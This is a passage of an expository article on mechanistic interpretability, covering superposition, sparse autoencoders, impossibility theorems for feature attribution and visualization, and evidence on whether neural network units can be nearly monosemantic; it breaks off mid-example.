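# Limits of feature interpretability: can any choice of units in a neural network stay interpretable everywhere?

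## Units, features and what it means for an interpretation to break down

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. An automatic process called training sets the numerical weights that connect each layer to the next, so nobody knows in advance what the numbers inside the network stand for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out, by dividing the activity inside a network into units and attaching a meaning to each. For example, one unit responds to curves and another to French text.

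Researchers study a network piece by piece because the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of its dimensions, and no one could list what the network does on each input. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled program without its variable names. The program's memory is also a space of very many dimensions, but engineers can divide it into variables and understand each one separately. A unit in a network corresponds to a variable in a program. This approach works only if each unit keeps the same meaning across inputs. If a memory location held a date on some runs and a bank balance on others, it would mislead anyone who had labelled it after watching only the first kind of run.

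### Neurons and directions

For each input, a layer produces d numbers, called its activations. We can treat them as the coordinates of a point, or vector, h in d-dimensional space. Each neuron corresponds to one axis of that space, and its activation is the position of h along that axis. A direction is any fixed weighted sum of neurons, such as 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. A single neuron is the special case where every other neuron has a weight of zero.

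Neurons are the obvious units to try first, partly because many layers apply a ReLU to each neuron separately. A ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Applying it this way gives the neuron axes a special status, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a privileged basis. Other parts of a network have no privileged basis. One example is the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. No operation there singles out the axes, so there is no reason to expect one coordinate to mean anything by itself.

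Some neurons seem to be monosemantic, meaning that they have only one meaning. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. They gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. When they generated images to excite one of the neurons, they got curves. When they rotated a picture, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the one for the next angle started. They also read a curve-detecting procedure off the weights and rebuilt it by hand.

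The same network contains a neuron, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a common theme by generating images that excite the neuron, but the images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no shared property. A neuron like this, with several unrelated meanings, is called polysemantic. Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible links that no one can examine separately.

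*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation changes the network's behaviour on both. A concept here is roughly a property of the input that a person could name. Barez and colleagues also allow for concepts that no human has a word for, so a unit might have a single meaning and still look incoherent to everyone who inspects it.

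If neurons make poor units, other directions in activation space may work better. A feature is a unit proposed as the network's own representation of one concept, and it is usually a direction in that space. A more precise definition has been hard to find. Elhage and colleagues considered three, and their working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a whole neuron. They acknowledged that this is slightly circular.

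### Superposition and interference

Polysemantic neurons can be harmless. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the simplest case, in which two features are stored along perpendicular directions and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but no information is lost, because reversing the rotation separates them again. An analyst who finds the right two directions can therefore use them as perfectly interpretable units.

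The harder case is a layer with more features than dimensions. A d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Storing extra features along these overlapping directions is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, the false contribution that active features make to the reading of another feature. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they seldom interfere, and the benefit of storing more of them can outweigh the interference.

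Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces this arrangement unprompted, in a model small enough to draw. They took lists x of five feature strengths, some more important than others, and trained a network to compress each list into two numbers and rebuild it:

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h is the compressed version and x′ the reconstruction. The columns of the matrix W are the directions assigned to the five features, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, such a network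 never does better by storing more features than it has dimensions.

Three features in a plane are enough to work through the arithmetic. Draw three arrows of length one from a common point, 120 degrees apart, and call them w₁, w₂ and w₃. The overlap between any two is their dot product, cos 120° = −½. If the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, none of them negative, the layer's activation is

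h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃

An analyst can read feature 3 by taking the dot product of h with w₃. This is a linear readout, a fixed weighted sum of the layer's activations, and it gives

w₃ · h = f₃ − ½f₁ − ½f₂

When feature 3 is inactive, its correct reading is 0. But if feature 1 is active at strength 1, feature 3 reads −½. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, it reads −1, which is as large as a real signal of strength 1 but has the wrong sign. A ReLU corrects both errors because it turns every negative reading into 0. Shi and colleagues point out that when only one feature is active, the ReLU makes all three features read correctly, whatever the active feature's strength.

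The ReLU does not correct the readings of active features. With features 1 and 2 both at strength 1, each reading is 1 − ½ = ½, half the true value. If feature 2 has strength 0.4 instead, its reading is −0.1, which the ReLU sets to 0 even though the feature is present. If all three features are equally active, the arrows cancel and h = 0, which is also what the layer produces when no feature is present, so no method of reading h, linear or otherwise, can distinguish the two cases.

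Interference can also be positive, which makes an inactive feature appear active. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31. An inactive feature therefore reads about 0.31 when one neighbour is active at full strength and 0.62 when both are, and a ReLU lets these readings through. Elhage and colleagues found that slightly negative offsets in b partly corrected this in their trained networks by cutting off small false readings, while somewhat longer arrows made up for what the offsets subtracted from true readings.

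How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each of the three features in the plane is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others. Two or more will then be active together on about three inputs in ten thousand. Checking the readings on ordinary inputs will therefore rarely reveal an error, even though anyone who can choose the input can produce one at will. In wider layers, more features can be active at once before the readings become unreliable, up to limits that theorists have tried to determine.

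Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis in real language models, as opposed to toy ones. The hypothesis predicts polysemantic neurons, but these can also form in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Drawing features as arrows assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions and that a layer's activation is approximately the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the current use of the phrase to *Toy Models of Superposition* and counts 447 new papers that used it in 2025, up from two in 2022. The survey distinguishes a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Known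 counterexamples are evidence against the strong version, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because no single failure counts against it.

Whether a representation looks linear also depends on which concepts the analyst tries. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Linear readouts distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but readouts for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent. The network did encode the board linearly, but not in the terms a human observer would have tried first.

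The phrase also covers at least three claims, which Yao, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*: that a concept corresponds to a constant shift in the activations, that a linear readout can recover the concept, and that the whole activation is a sum of feature directions. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. For example, a direction that works well for reading out a concept may not be the right direction to add to insert it.

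### How a sparse autoencoder finds units

If activations really are sums of a few directions out of a large stock, it should be possible to work backwards and recover the stock. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on activations recorded at one place in the network under study. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z₁, z₂, …, zₘ. Its second half, the decoder, uses them to rebuild the vector:

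ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dⱼ is a learned direction, zⱼ says how strongly that direction is active on the present input, and m is the number of directions, usually several times the number of neurons. The full set of directions is the dictionary. (Many versions add a constant vector to the sum.) Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over a large collection of activations:

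L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The term ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true activation and the rebuilt one. The bracket adds up the sizes of all the z's, which penalises using many directions at once. The researcher chooses the positive number λ, which sets how much this penalty counts relative to the reconstruction error.

*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book-length theory of deep learning, explains that the reconstruction error keeps the encoder from producing neat labels that fail to preserve the activation, while the penalty keeps it from using many small z's on every input. The SAE could still lower the penalty without making anything sparser by shrinking every z and lengthening every dⱼ to match, so researchers usually fix the length of each dⱼ at one. After training, typically fewer than one per cent of the z's are non-zero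 on a given input.

The formula contains no term for meaning. Researchers hope that sparse units will be monosemantic, but a low value of L does not establish that they are. A person or a language model supplies the meaning afterwards, by looking at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and writing a description. *DECODE* (2026) therefore distinguishes the unit from its explanation, the natural-language sentence that describes it. Either can be faulty. A clean unit can have a bad description, and a description based on the strongest examples may fit little else. According to *DECODE*, some faulty units even look monosemantic in isolation, so tests that examine one unit at a time miss the problem.

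### Breakdown regimes

An interpretation of a unit predicts that the unit will be active when its concept is present and inactive when it is not. A breakdown regime is a set of inputs or activation levels on which the unit's stated meaning does not predict what the unit does. If neuron 4e:55 is labelled "cat faces", for example, photographs of car fronts are a breakdown regime, because the neuron also responds to them.

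An interpretation can break down when activations are weak. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on curve detectors doesn't rule out other stimuli that activate these neurons rarely or weakly. Crowding is another cause. For example, three equally active features that share a plane can cancel out, which looks the same as none being active. On unfamiliar input, a relation that held in one test may fail in the next. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test by adding and subtracting directions, but under 30 per cent in a larger test that Lee and colleagues cite. Finally, some concepts need more than one direction. Language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, which takes two dimensions to describe.

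A better choice of units fixes some of these failures. Directions can separate features that a rotated pair of neurons mixes together, and a plane can represent a circle that no line can. But no choice of units can distinguish two inputs that produce the same activation. The remaining failures matter most to anyone who wants to explain the network as a whole. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard interference among a network's weights as a central issue in moving from why a model behaved as it did on one example to how it works in general. Does some choice of units keep its meaning on every input, or does every choice break down on some inputs? If every choice does, are those inputs ones that the network ordinarily receives?

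## What the impossibility claim says and what a proof would need

The claim that no choice of units stays interpretable everywhere has several versions. Some are false, some are trivially true, and proving the others would teach us something about real networks. We need a little notation to tell them apart.

Let uⱼ(x) be the activation of unit j on input x, and let mⱼ(x) be the activation that the unit's stated meaning predicts. If the label is "French text", for example, m is zero on an English sentence and high on a French one. The error on an input is the largest gap between the two across all the units:

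err(x) = the largest value of |uⱼ(x) − mⱼ(x)| over all j

Write ε for the largest error an analyst will tolerate, on a scale where a fully active unit reads 1. The breakdown regime is then the set of inputs with err(x) > ε, and the impossibility claim is:

for every choice of units and meanings, there is an input x with err(x) > ε

The claim is that every choice of units fails on at least one input, which can differ from choice to choice. One set of units may therefore work on an input where another fails, as long as the first set fails on some other input. A stronger claim would be that every choice fails on the same input.

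A proof also has to specify which choices count as "every choice". Otherwise, an analyst could define a unit's meaning as "whatever makes this unit fire", which predicts the activation perfectly but explains nothing, or pick a single unit that is always zero and label it "never active". A reasonable rule is that each unit stands for one concept with a short description, and that the units together account for the layer's activity. Several units can stand for the same concept, because the impossibility claim concerns only whether each unit has one concept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats that as a separate criterion from whether each concept has one unit. Refuting one choice is not enough, since Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several explanations can fit the same small network.

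### Which networks, which inputs and how much error

The claim is false if it covers all networks. A counterexample is a layer of three neurons whose input is three numbers between 0 and 1, giving the strengths of red, green and blue in a patch of colour. Each neuron connects to a different number with a weight of 1 and to the other two with a weight of 0, so its activation equals the strength of its colour, and err(x) = 0 on every input.

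Training can produce neurons like these too. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) scores a neuron by presenting features one at a time at full strength, then dividing its largest response by the sum of its positive responses. A neuron that responds equally to three features scores ⅓, and one that responds to a single feature scores 1. In a trained toy network with 1,024 neurons, the scores had a sharp spike at 1. This is limited evidence that the neurons are interpretable, because the score doesn't test features that occur together. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(f₁ − f₂) scores 1 because it responds to feature 1 alone but not to feature 2 alone. When both features are fully active, it outputs zero, so the label "feature 1" is wrong for that input.

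The claim therefore has to be about a specific class of networks, such as networks that store more features than they have dimensions, or large networks trained on ordinary text. A theorem can cover the first class directly, but applying it to the second also requires showing that those trained networks have the property the theorem assumes.

The impossibility claim also has to name a class of inputs. The loosest version allows any activation vector, including vectors that no input produces. Suppose three features sharing a plane stand for "entirely in French", "entirely in German" and "entirely in Italian". Some vector could make two of them fully active at once, but no sentence would produce it. A failure at that vector would matter to a researcher who edits activations by hand, but not to one who only feeds the network text. A stricter version allows only inputs that someone could supply,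 however odd. The strictest requires failures on some share of the inputs that the network ordinarily receives.

The last thing to fix is the tolerance, ε. At ε = 0, the claim is nearly trivial for any complicated network. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity) and proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must disagree with it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function and have the same shortest program, so the explanation could not be simpler than the model.

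Probably no short program computes the activation of a unit deep inside a large network, and if so, no short description matches it exactly. But the mismatch could be tiny. The minimum error that Rao derives for such descriptions is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which could be a change in the last digit for an activation stored to seven digits.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the model is complicated. Leaving out small terms, they prove that

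surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the output

with all three averaged over inputs and measured in bits. "Surprise" is low when the model gives the correct output a high probability, and the right-hand side is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. The inequality holds because a completely faithful explanation allows anyone to recompute the model's probabilities, and those probabilities can be used to compress the correct output into roughly as many bits as the surprise. The explanation and the compressed output together therefore describe the output in full, and they cannot be shorter than its shortest description. If the model is good and the outputs are complex, the explanation has to be long.

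Suzuki and Wang note that the argument also covers a network's internal activity, if one appends the internal values to the output. However, they use "completely faithful" to mean that the explanation recovers the model's probabilities to any desired precision. They leave partly faithful explanations, the only kind interpretability researchers have hoped for, to future work.

Rao shows that if some error is allowed, an explanation always exists for a model whose output changes at a limited rate. Dividing the input space into small enough cubes and listing one output for each keeps the error within any positive tolerance. The list is useless in practice because the number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, but a shorter explanation may exist.

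For some functions, no choice of units stays interpretable everywhere. Rao argues that, for a random yes/no function of n bits, with very high probability any explanation shorter than roughly the full table of 2ⁿ answers is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. As stated, this is too strong, since an explanation that listed three quarters of the answers and guessed the rest would be wrong on only about an eighth. Rao's counting argument works for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the table's length. But trained networks are far from random functions, so the result doesn't transfer to them. The claim worth proving or refuting is about large trained networks, inputs that can occur, and errors big enough to mislead someone.

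### How both sides can be right

The opposing position, that approximately monosemantic units exist, looks like this in the same notation:

for some choice of units and meanings, the probability that err(x) > ε is at most δ

Here x is an ordinary input drawn at random, and δ is a small number that the analyst chooses. On this view, some choice of units has a small breakdown regime, while the impossibility view is that every choice has at least some inputs in its breakdown regime. Both can be true, because a set can be small without being empty. They contradict each other only if δ is zero and every input has some chance of occurring.

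Both are true for the three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The layer produces h = 0 both when no feature is active and when all three are fully active, so any unit for feature 1 that depends only on h gives the same reading in both cases. The correct readings are 0 and 1, so the unit is wrong by at least ½ in one of them. Every choice of units for these three features therefore fails at any tolerance below ½.

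But if each feature is independently active on one input in a hundred, the ReLU readings are wrong on only about three inputs in ten thousand. The same units are approximately monosemantic with ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.0003.

This example also shows that whether the impossibility claim is true depends on what counts as a meaning. If the first axis of the plane points along w₁, the first coordinate of h equals f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃ on every input. If weighted sums of concepts count as meanings, both coordinates have exact descriptions, and the claim is false for this layer.

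Refuting approximate monosemanticity requires proving that, for every choice of units, the probability of an error above ε is greater than δ. This result would imply the worst-case claim, but not vice versa.

The number of units matters too, because err(x) measures the worst unit on each input. If each of 10,000 units fails on one input in 100,000, as many as one input in ten could have a failing unit. That may be too many for someone trying to explain the whole layer, even though someone monitoring a single unit can tolerate its failure rate.

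### Five criteria for "monosemantic"

The error defined above compares a unit's activation with a prediction, which is only one way to judge whether the unit has a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, finds five criteria in current use:

- The unit fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
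- Its behaviour has a short description in ordinary language.
- It plays a single causal role in the network's computation.
- It cannot be split into smaller components.

A unit that fires on all French text and nothing else passes the detection test. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, by Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, turns this test into a score for how well a unit's activations separate different concepts. But the French unit might do badly on coherence, which *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) measures by checking which other units are active on the same inputs. A unit for bird wings should score well because beaks and feathers usually appear alongside wings, whereas French recipes, contracts and love letters have much less in common.

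The same unit could also detect French perfectly but have no causal role because later layers don't use it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a common case of this kind, in which a linear readout recovers a concept accurately but pushing activations along the same direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour. They distinguish correlational from interventional evidence. If a unit's activation predicts that a model will refuse a request, refusal can be read from that layer. To show that the unit affects refusal, a researcher has to change its activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes, and the result holds only for the conditions tested.

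A short description is limited evidence that a unit is interpretable, since Joshi and colleagues report that automatic scoring can give high marks to descriptions of random structure. A unit can also have one clear causal role but no short description, if it represents a concept that nobody has a word for. The French unit might split into one unit for recipes and one for contracts, and it is debatable whether that counts against the original unit's interpretability.

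*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that only two conditions define monosemanticity: the unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The paper treats other criteria either as inconclusive evidence or as properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. Stability, a structural property of units studied in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), is an example of useful but inconclusive evidence. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE, it had a rank correlation of 0.71 with measured monosemanticity, so stable units tended to be more monosemantic, but with many exceptions.

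Anyone proving an impossibility theorem has to pick one of these criteria. The formula for err(x) tests detection. To test causal role, replace it with the difference between the actual effect of changing a unit on the output and the effect predicted from the unit's meaning. A unit can have a small error of one kind and a large error of the other, so a theorem about detection would not settle the causal question.

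### A theorem about feature attribution

Two impossibility theorems about other interpretability tools are good models for a theorem about units, because their assumptions are explicit and their proofs show exactly where the tools fail. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that score how much each input variable contributed to a model's output on one example. (In that literature a "feature" is an input variable, such as a loan applicant's income or a single pixel, rather than a direction inside a network.)

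Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the example x with a baseline, such as an all-black image or the training data. Both are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the model's average output on the baseline. Both are also linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, each variable's score depends only on that variable's function.

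People use these scores to answer questions about small changes, such as whether the applicant's chance of approval would go up if their income rose slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a choice between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near x. For each hypothesis, they measure how reliably a user can identify it from the scores, in the worst case over all models that fit it. They prove that, for any complete and linear method and any rule for turning scores into answers, these two success rates add up to at most 1, which is the total a coin flip achieves.

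The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some examples outside the neighbourhood of x that the question is about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with straight-line pieces further away, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do.

A model with one variable shows the idea of the proof. Let x = 0, let the baseline be the single point 2, and suppose the user wants to know how the model behaves between −1 and 1. One model, f, has f(t) = t up to t = 1 and then falls back to 0 at t = 2. The other model is −f. Completeness requires the score to equal the output at 0 minus the output at 2, which is 0 for both models. But f rises near x and −f falls, so any conclusion a user draws from the score about whether the output rises or falls there is wrong for one of them. The full proof allows any behaviour near x and chooses the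 slope of a line outside that neighbourhood to give the score any desired value. Linearity extends the argument to models with many variables.

The theorem concerns the worst case over models, so it leaves open whether the same failures occur in ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues first analysed a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, at x = 1. For suitable baselines with a mean of zero, the sign of the score disagreed with the sign of the true slope for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. These experiments make the theorem much more worrying because they show that the failures aren't confined to models constructed to cause them.

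The theorem leaves several ways to get a correct answer. These methods give correct answers if the model is linear. If the question concerns a small enough change, the gradient (the slope of the model at x) gives the answer. A user can also skip the scores and run the model many times on altered inputs. For a model whose output changes at a limited rate, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten pixels for an influence on the output, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms.

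### A theorem about feature visualization

Feature visualization generates an image that excites a unit as strongly as possible. Olah and colleagues used it on curve detectors and on the neuron for cats and cars. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ask how well such images let a user predict the unit's response f(x) to other images. They assume an ideal version of the method, which supplies the exact inputs that produce the highest and lowest responses, along with those two values. The user may then apply any procedure to make predictions.

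Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for several broad classes of function, including neural networks, no procedure for predicting a function's output from its visualization can guarantee an error smaller than half the function's range. A user could get the same guarantee by ignoring the images and always guessing halfway between the highest and lowest values. For every function f in the class and every procedure, there is another function f′ in the class that has the same visualization as f, and the procedure's prediction for f′ is wrong by at least half the range at some input. They also prove that a user can't even reliably tell whether a response is closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

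The proof relies on the fact that we can learn little about the rest of a function from the location of its maximum. For example, two units could respond to brightness, measured from 0 to 1, with both outputting 0 in total darkness and 1 at full brightness. The first stays close to 0 until brightness reaches 0.99, then rises steeply. The second rises steeply almost at once, then stays close to 1. Their visualizations are identical because both peak at full brightness, but at brightness 0.5 the first unit's output is close to 0 and the second's is close to 1. Knowing that the response never falls as brightness increases, or that its graph consists of straight line segments, doesn't help, because both units have both properties.

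Geirhos and colleagues proved that every function, apart from a few special cases such as constant ones, has a counterpart that looks the same under visualization but behaves differently. This is the strongest statement available between two alternatives. Finding a single function that visualization fails to predict would have been weak evidence against the method. Showing that every procedure fails on every function is impossible, because a procedure that always predicts one particular function is right whenever that function is the true one. The claim about units must also be stronger than "some label fails", which is obvious, and weaker than "every label fails on every input", which is false if any label is ever right.

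The error in this theorem is the worst over all possible images, including ones that look nothing like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested the method on real networks. They first showed that deception is possible by building a circuit into InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of feathers as usual but produces a doughnut as its visualization. When they manipulated every unit in the last layer with such circuits, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They then found that, through roughly the first two thirds of the unmodified network's layers, a visualization of a class caused activations about as different from those caused by photographs of that class as from those caused by photographs of something else. This shows that the network processes the visualizations differently from the images they are supposed to explain, though it doesn't prove that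 the visualizations give wrong labels.

The main way to make visualization reliable is to know a lot about the unit in advance. It works if the unit is known to compute a constant function or a linear function of one variable. If the unit's response is known to change slowly enough, a user can at least tell whether it is closer to its maximum or its minimum. Networks could also be designed to guarantee such properties. Geirhos and colleagues argue that adding more examples would not be enough, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ near them. This matters for SAEs because researchers usually label an SAE unit from the inputs that activate it most strongly.

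### From methods to units

In both theorems, a method reduces two functions that behave differently to the same summary. The summary omits the difference, but either function might be easy to interpret for someone who could see all of that function. In the red, green and blue network, for example, each neuron has an exact meaning, but the visualization theorem still applies. An image that maximises the red neuron is equally compatible with a neuron that ignores red below 99 per cent strength.

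A reliable method can't make an uninterpretable unit interpretable. Someone who recorded how neuron 4e:55 responds to every existing photograph would know exactly what it does, but the neuron would still respond to both cats and cars.

Bilodeau and colleagues and Geirhos and colleagues hold the summary fixed and vary the model, but a proof about units also has to hold the network fixed, give the analyst access to every weight and activation, and vary the input. The same style of proof can work if two inputs produce the same activation h but differ by more than 2ε in the strength of some concept. Any unit for that concept computed from h gives the same reading for both inputs, so it is wrong by more than ε on at least one of them. Such a pair is easy to find in the plane with three features. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, whether one exists depends on how many features the layer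 stores and how many can be active at once, which the capacity theorems address.

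## The case that nearly single-meaning units exist

Researchers who think nearly single-meaning units exist agree that neurons are poor candidates, but they argue that a learned dictionary supplies better ones. When the AI company Anthropic announced its first large study of sparse autoencoders in 2023, it wrote that there are "better units of analysis than individual neurons" and that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science".

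*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) sets three conditions for a useful dictionary. People must be able to describe when each unit is active, changing the unit must have effects that fit the description, and the units together must account for a large part of what the layer does. These conditions allow for some error, so the case for nearly single-meaning units depends on how closely real dictionaries meet them.

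### Why not fix the neurons?

An alternative is to train a network whose neurons have one meaning each. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing networks to keep very few neurons active at once, in some cases only one. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still hard to interpret.

They explain why with a network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Each input has one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature has a different correct next word. Training minimises the loss, which for a language model is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network is certain when it sees A but has to spread its guess over three words the rest of the time:

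loss = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has two words to choose between:

loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture would not make language models fully monosemantic. A sparse autoencoder instead minimises squared error, which doesn't necessarily reward mixing features in this way.

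Neurons might still be usable if analysts also considered how strongly they fire. *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, a 2026 paper on language models, found that even the neurons most closely associated with one concept also respond to others. However, different concepts tend to produce different levels of activation in the same neuron, with little overlap. The unit could then be a range of a neuron's activation instead of the whole neuron. But an input that contains several of the concepts might produce a level outside all their ranges, or within the range of the wrong concept.

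### Ratings of dictionary units and neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with one layer of 512 neurons. They recorded the layer's activations on 8 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and trained sparse autoencoders on them, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 directions.

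One of the researchers then rated 162 neurons and dictionary units without knowing which were which. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if a rater sees only their strongest examples, so the researcher saw examples from 11 levels across the whole range of activation and scored each level separately. The median score for neurons was 0, which meant that the researcher couldn't even guess at a meaning. The median for dictionary units was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

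Automated ratings also favoured dictionary units, but by a smaller margin. Anthropic's language model, Claude, wrote a description of each unit and then used it to judge which tokens the unit would make more likely to come next. It was right 74 per cent of the time for dictionary units and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These comparisons exclude 460 of the 4,096 dictionary units, which fired on fewer than one token in a million or not at all.

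It was unclear whether the method would scale from a one-layer network to a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions on the residual stream halfway through the model. A larger model, Claude 3 Opus, then wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen dictionary units and 100 randomly chosen neurons. The descriptions of the dictionary units predicted new activations significantly better than those of the neurons. The dictionary units were also mostly not copies of individual neurons. For 82 per cent of the units sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the unit above 0.3.

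Most of these ratings come from one person or from language models. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran a similar comparison with 481 people, using the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first set. If a unit responds to one recognisable pattern, the choice should be easy. The experiments covered 80 neurons in each network and, for each neuron, a direction learned from the images that activate it most. Across 16,835 responses, people consistently did better with the learned directions than with the neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 looked more interpretable than VGG16 only when people judged learned directions.

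Colin and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation rather than sparse autoencoders. It is an older method that also rebuilds activations as weighted sums of directions but allows no negative numbers. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, got their best results from an even simpler method, which sorts activations into clusters and uses the direction of each cluster's centre as a unit. On an automated measure of how similar a unit's top images are, these directions beat both the neurons and a sparse autoencoder. The vision experiments are therefore better evidence against using neurons as units than for using sparse autoencoders in particular.

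Good ratings also don't show that a dictionary contains the features the network uses. Shi and colleagues cite 2026 experiments on sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting positions during training. On several standard evaluations, these autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled the network's weights and trained a new dictionary on the result. Many of the new units responded to a single token, such as "file", and the team could make little sense of the rest. This suggests that interpretable units depend on what the network has learned, but it doesn't rule out that many other dictionaries would score just as well.

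### One unit from weak to strong activation

Bricken and colleagues examined a few units in much more detail, including one for Arabic script. They chose it partly because Arabic has its own characters, so a computer can check the label.

Only 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the training data are Arabic, but they make up 81 per cent of the tokens on which this unit is active. That share rises from 25 per cent when the unit is barely active to 98 per cent when its activation is above 5. Even the weakest activations are evidence of Arabic, because Arabic is about 190 times as common among them as in the data overall, but three quarters of them occur on other tokens.

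Weak false activations are small errors, so a large enough tolerance ε excludes them from the breakdown regime. The unit has a single meaning only "approximately", because the one meaning it has when strongly active often changes or disappears when it is weakly active.

Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations of each of four units on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label clearly fits). The Golden Gate Bridge unit's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, but its weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A unit for transport infrastructure responds strongly to trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly to instructions about which holes to put parts through. They chose these four units for their simple labels, but randomly selected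 dictionary units also scored significantly higher than neurons on the same scale.

There are several possible reasons for the weak activations. The network may use a low value to represent uncertainty, or to represent something related to the concept. Interference from overlapping features could also activate the unit a little, or the label could be slightly wrong. Finally, the dictionary's direction could be slightly off. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions w and v, and the learned direction d is tilted 10 degrees from w towards v:

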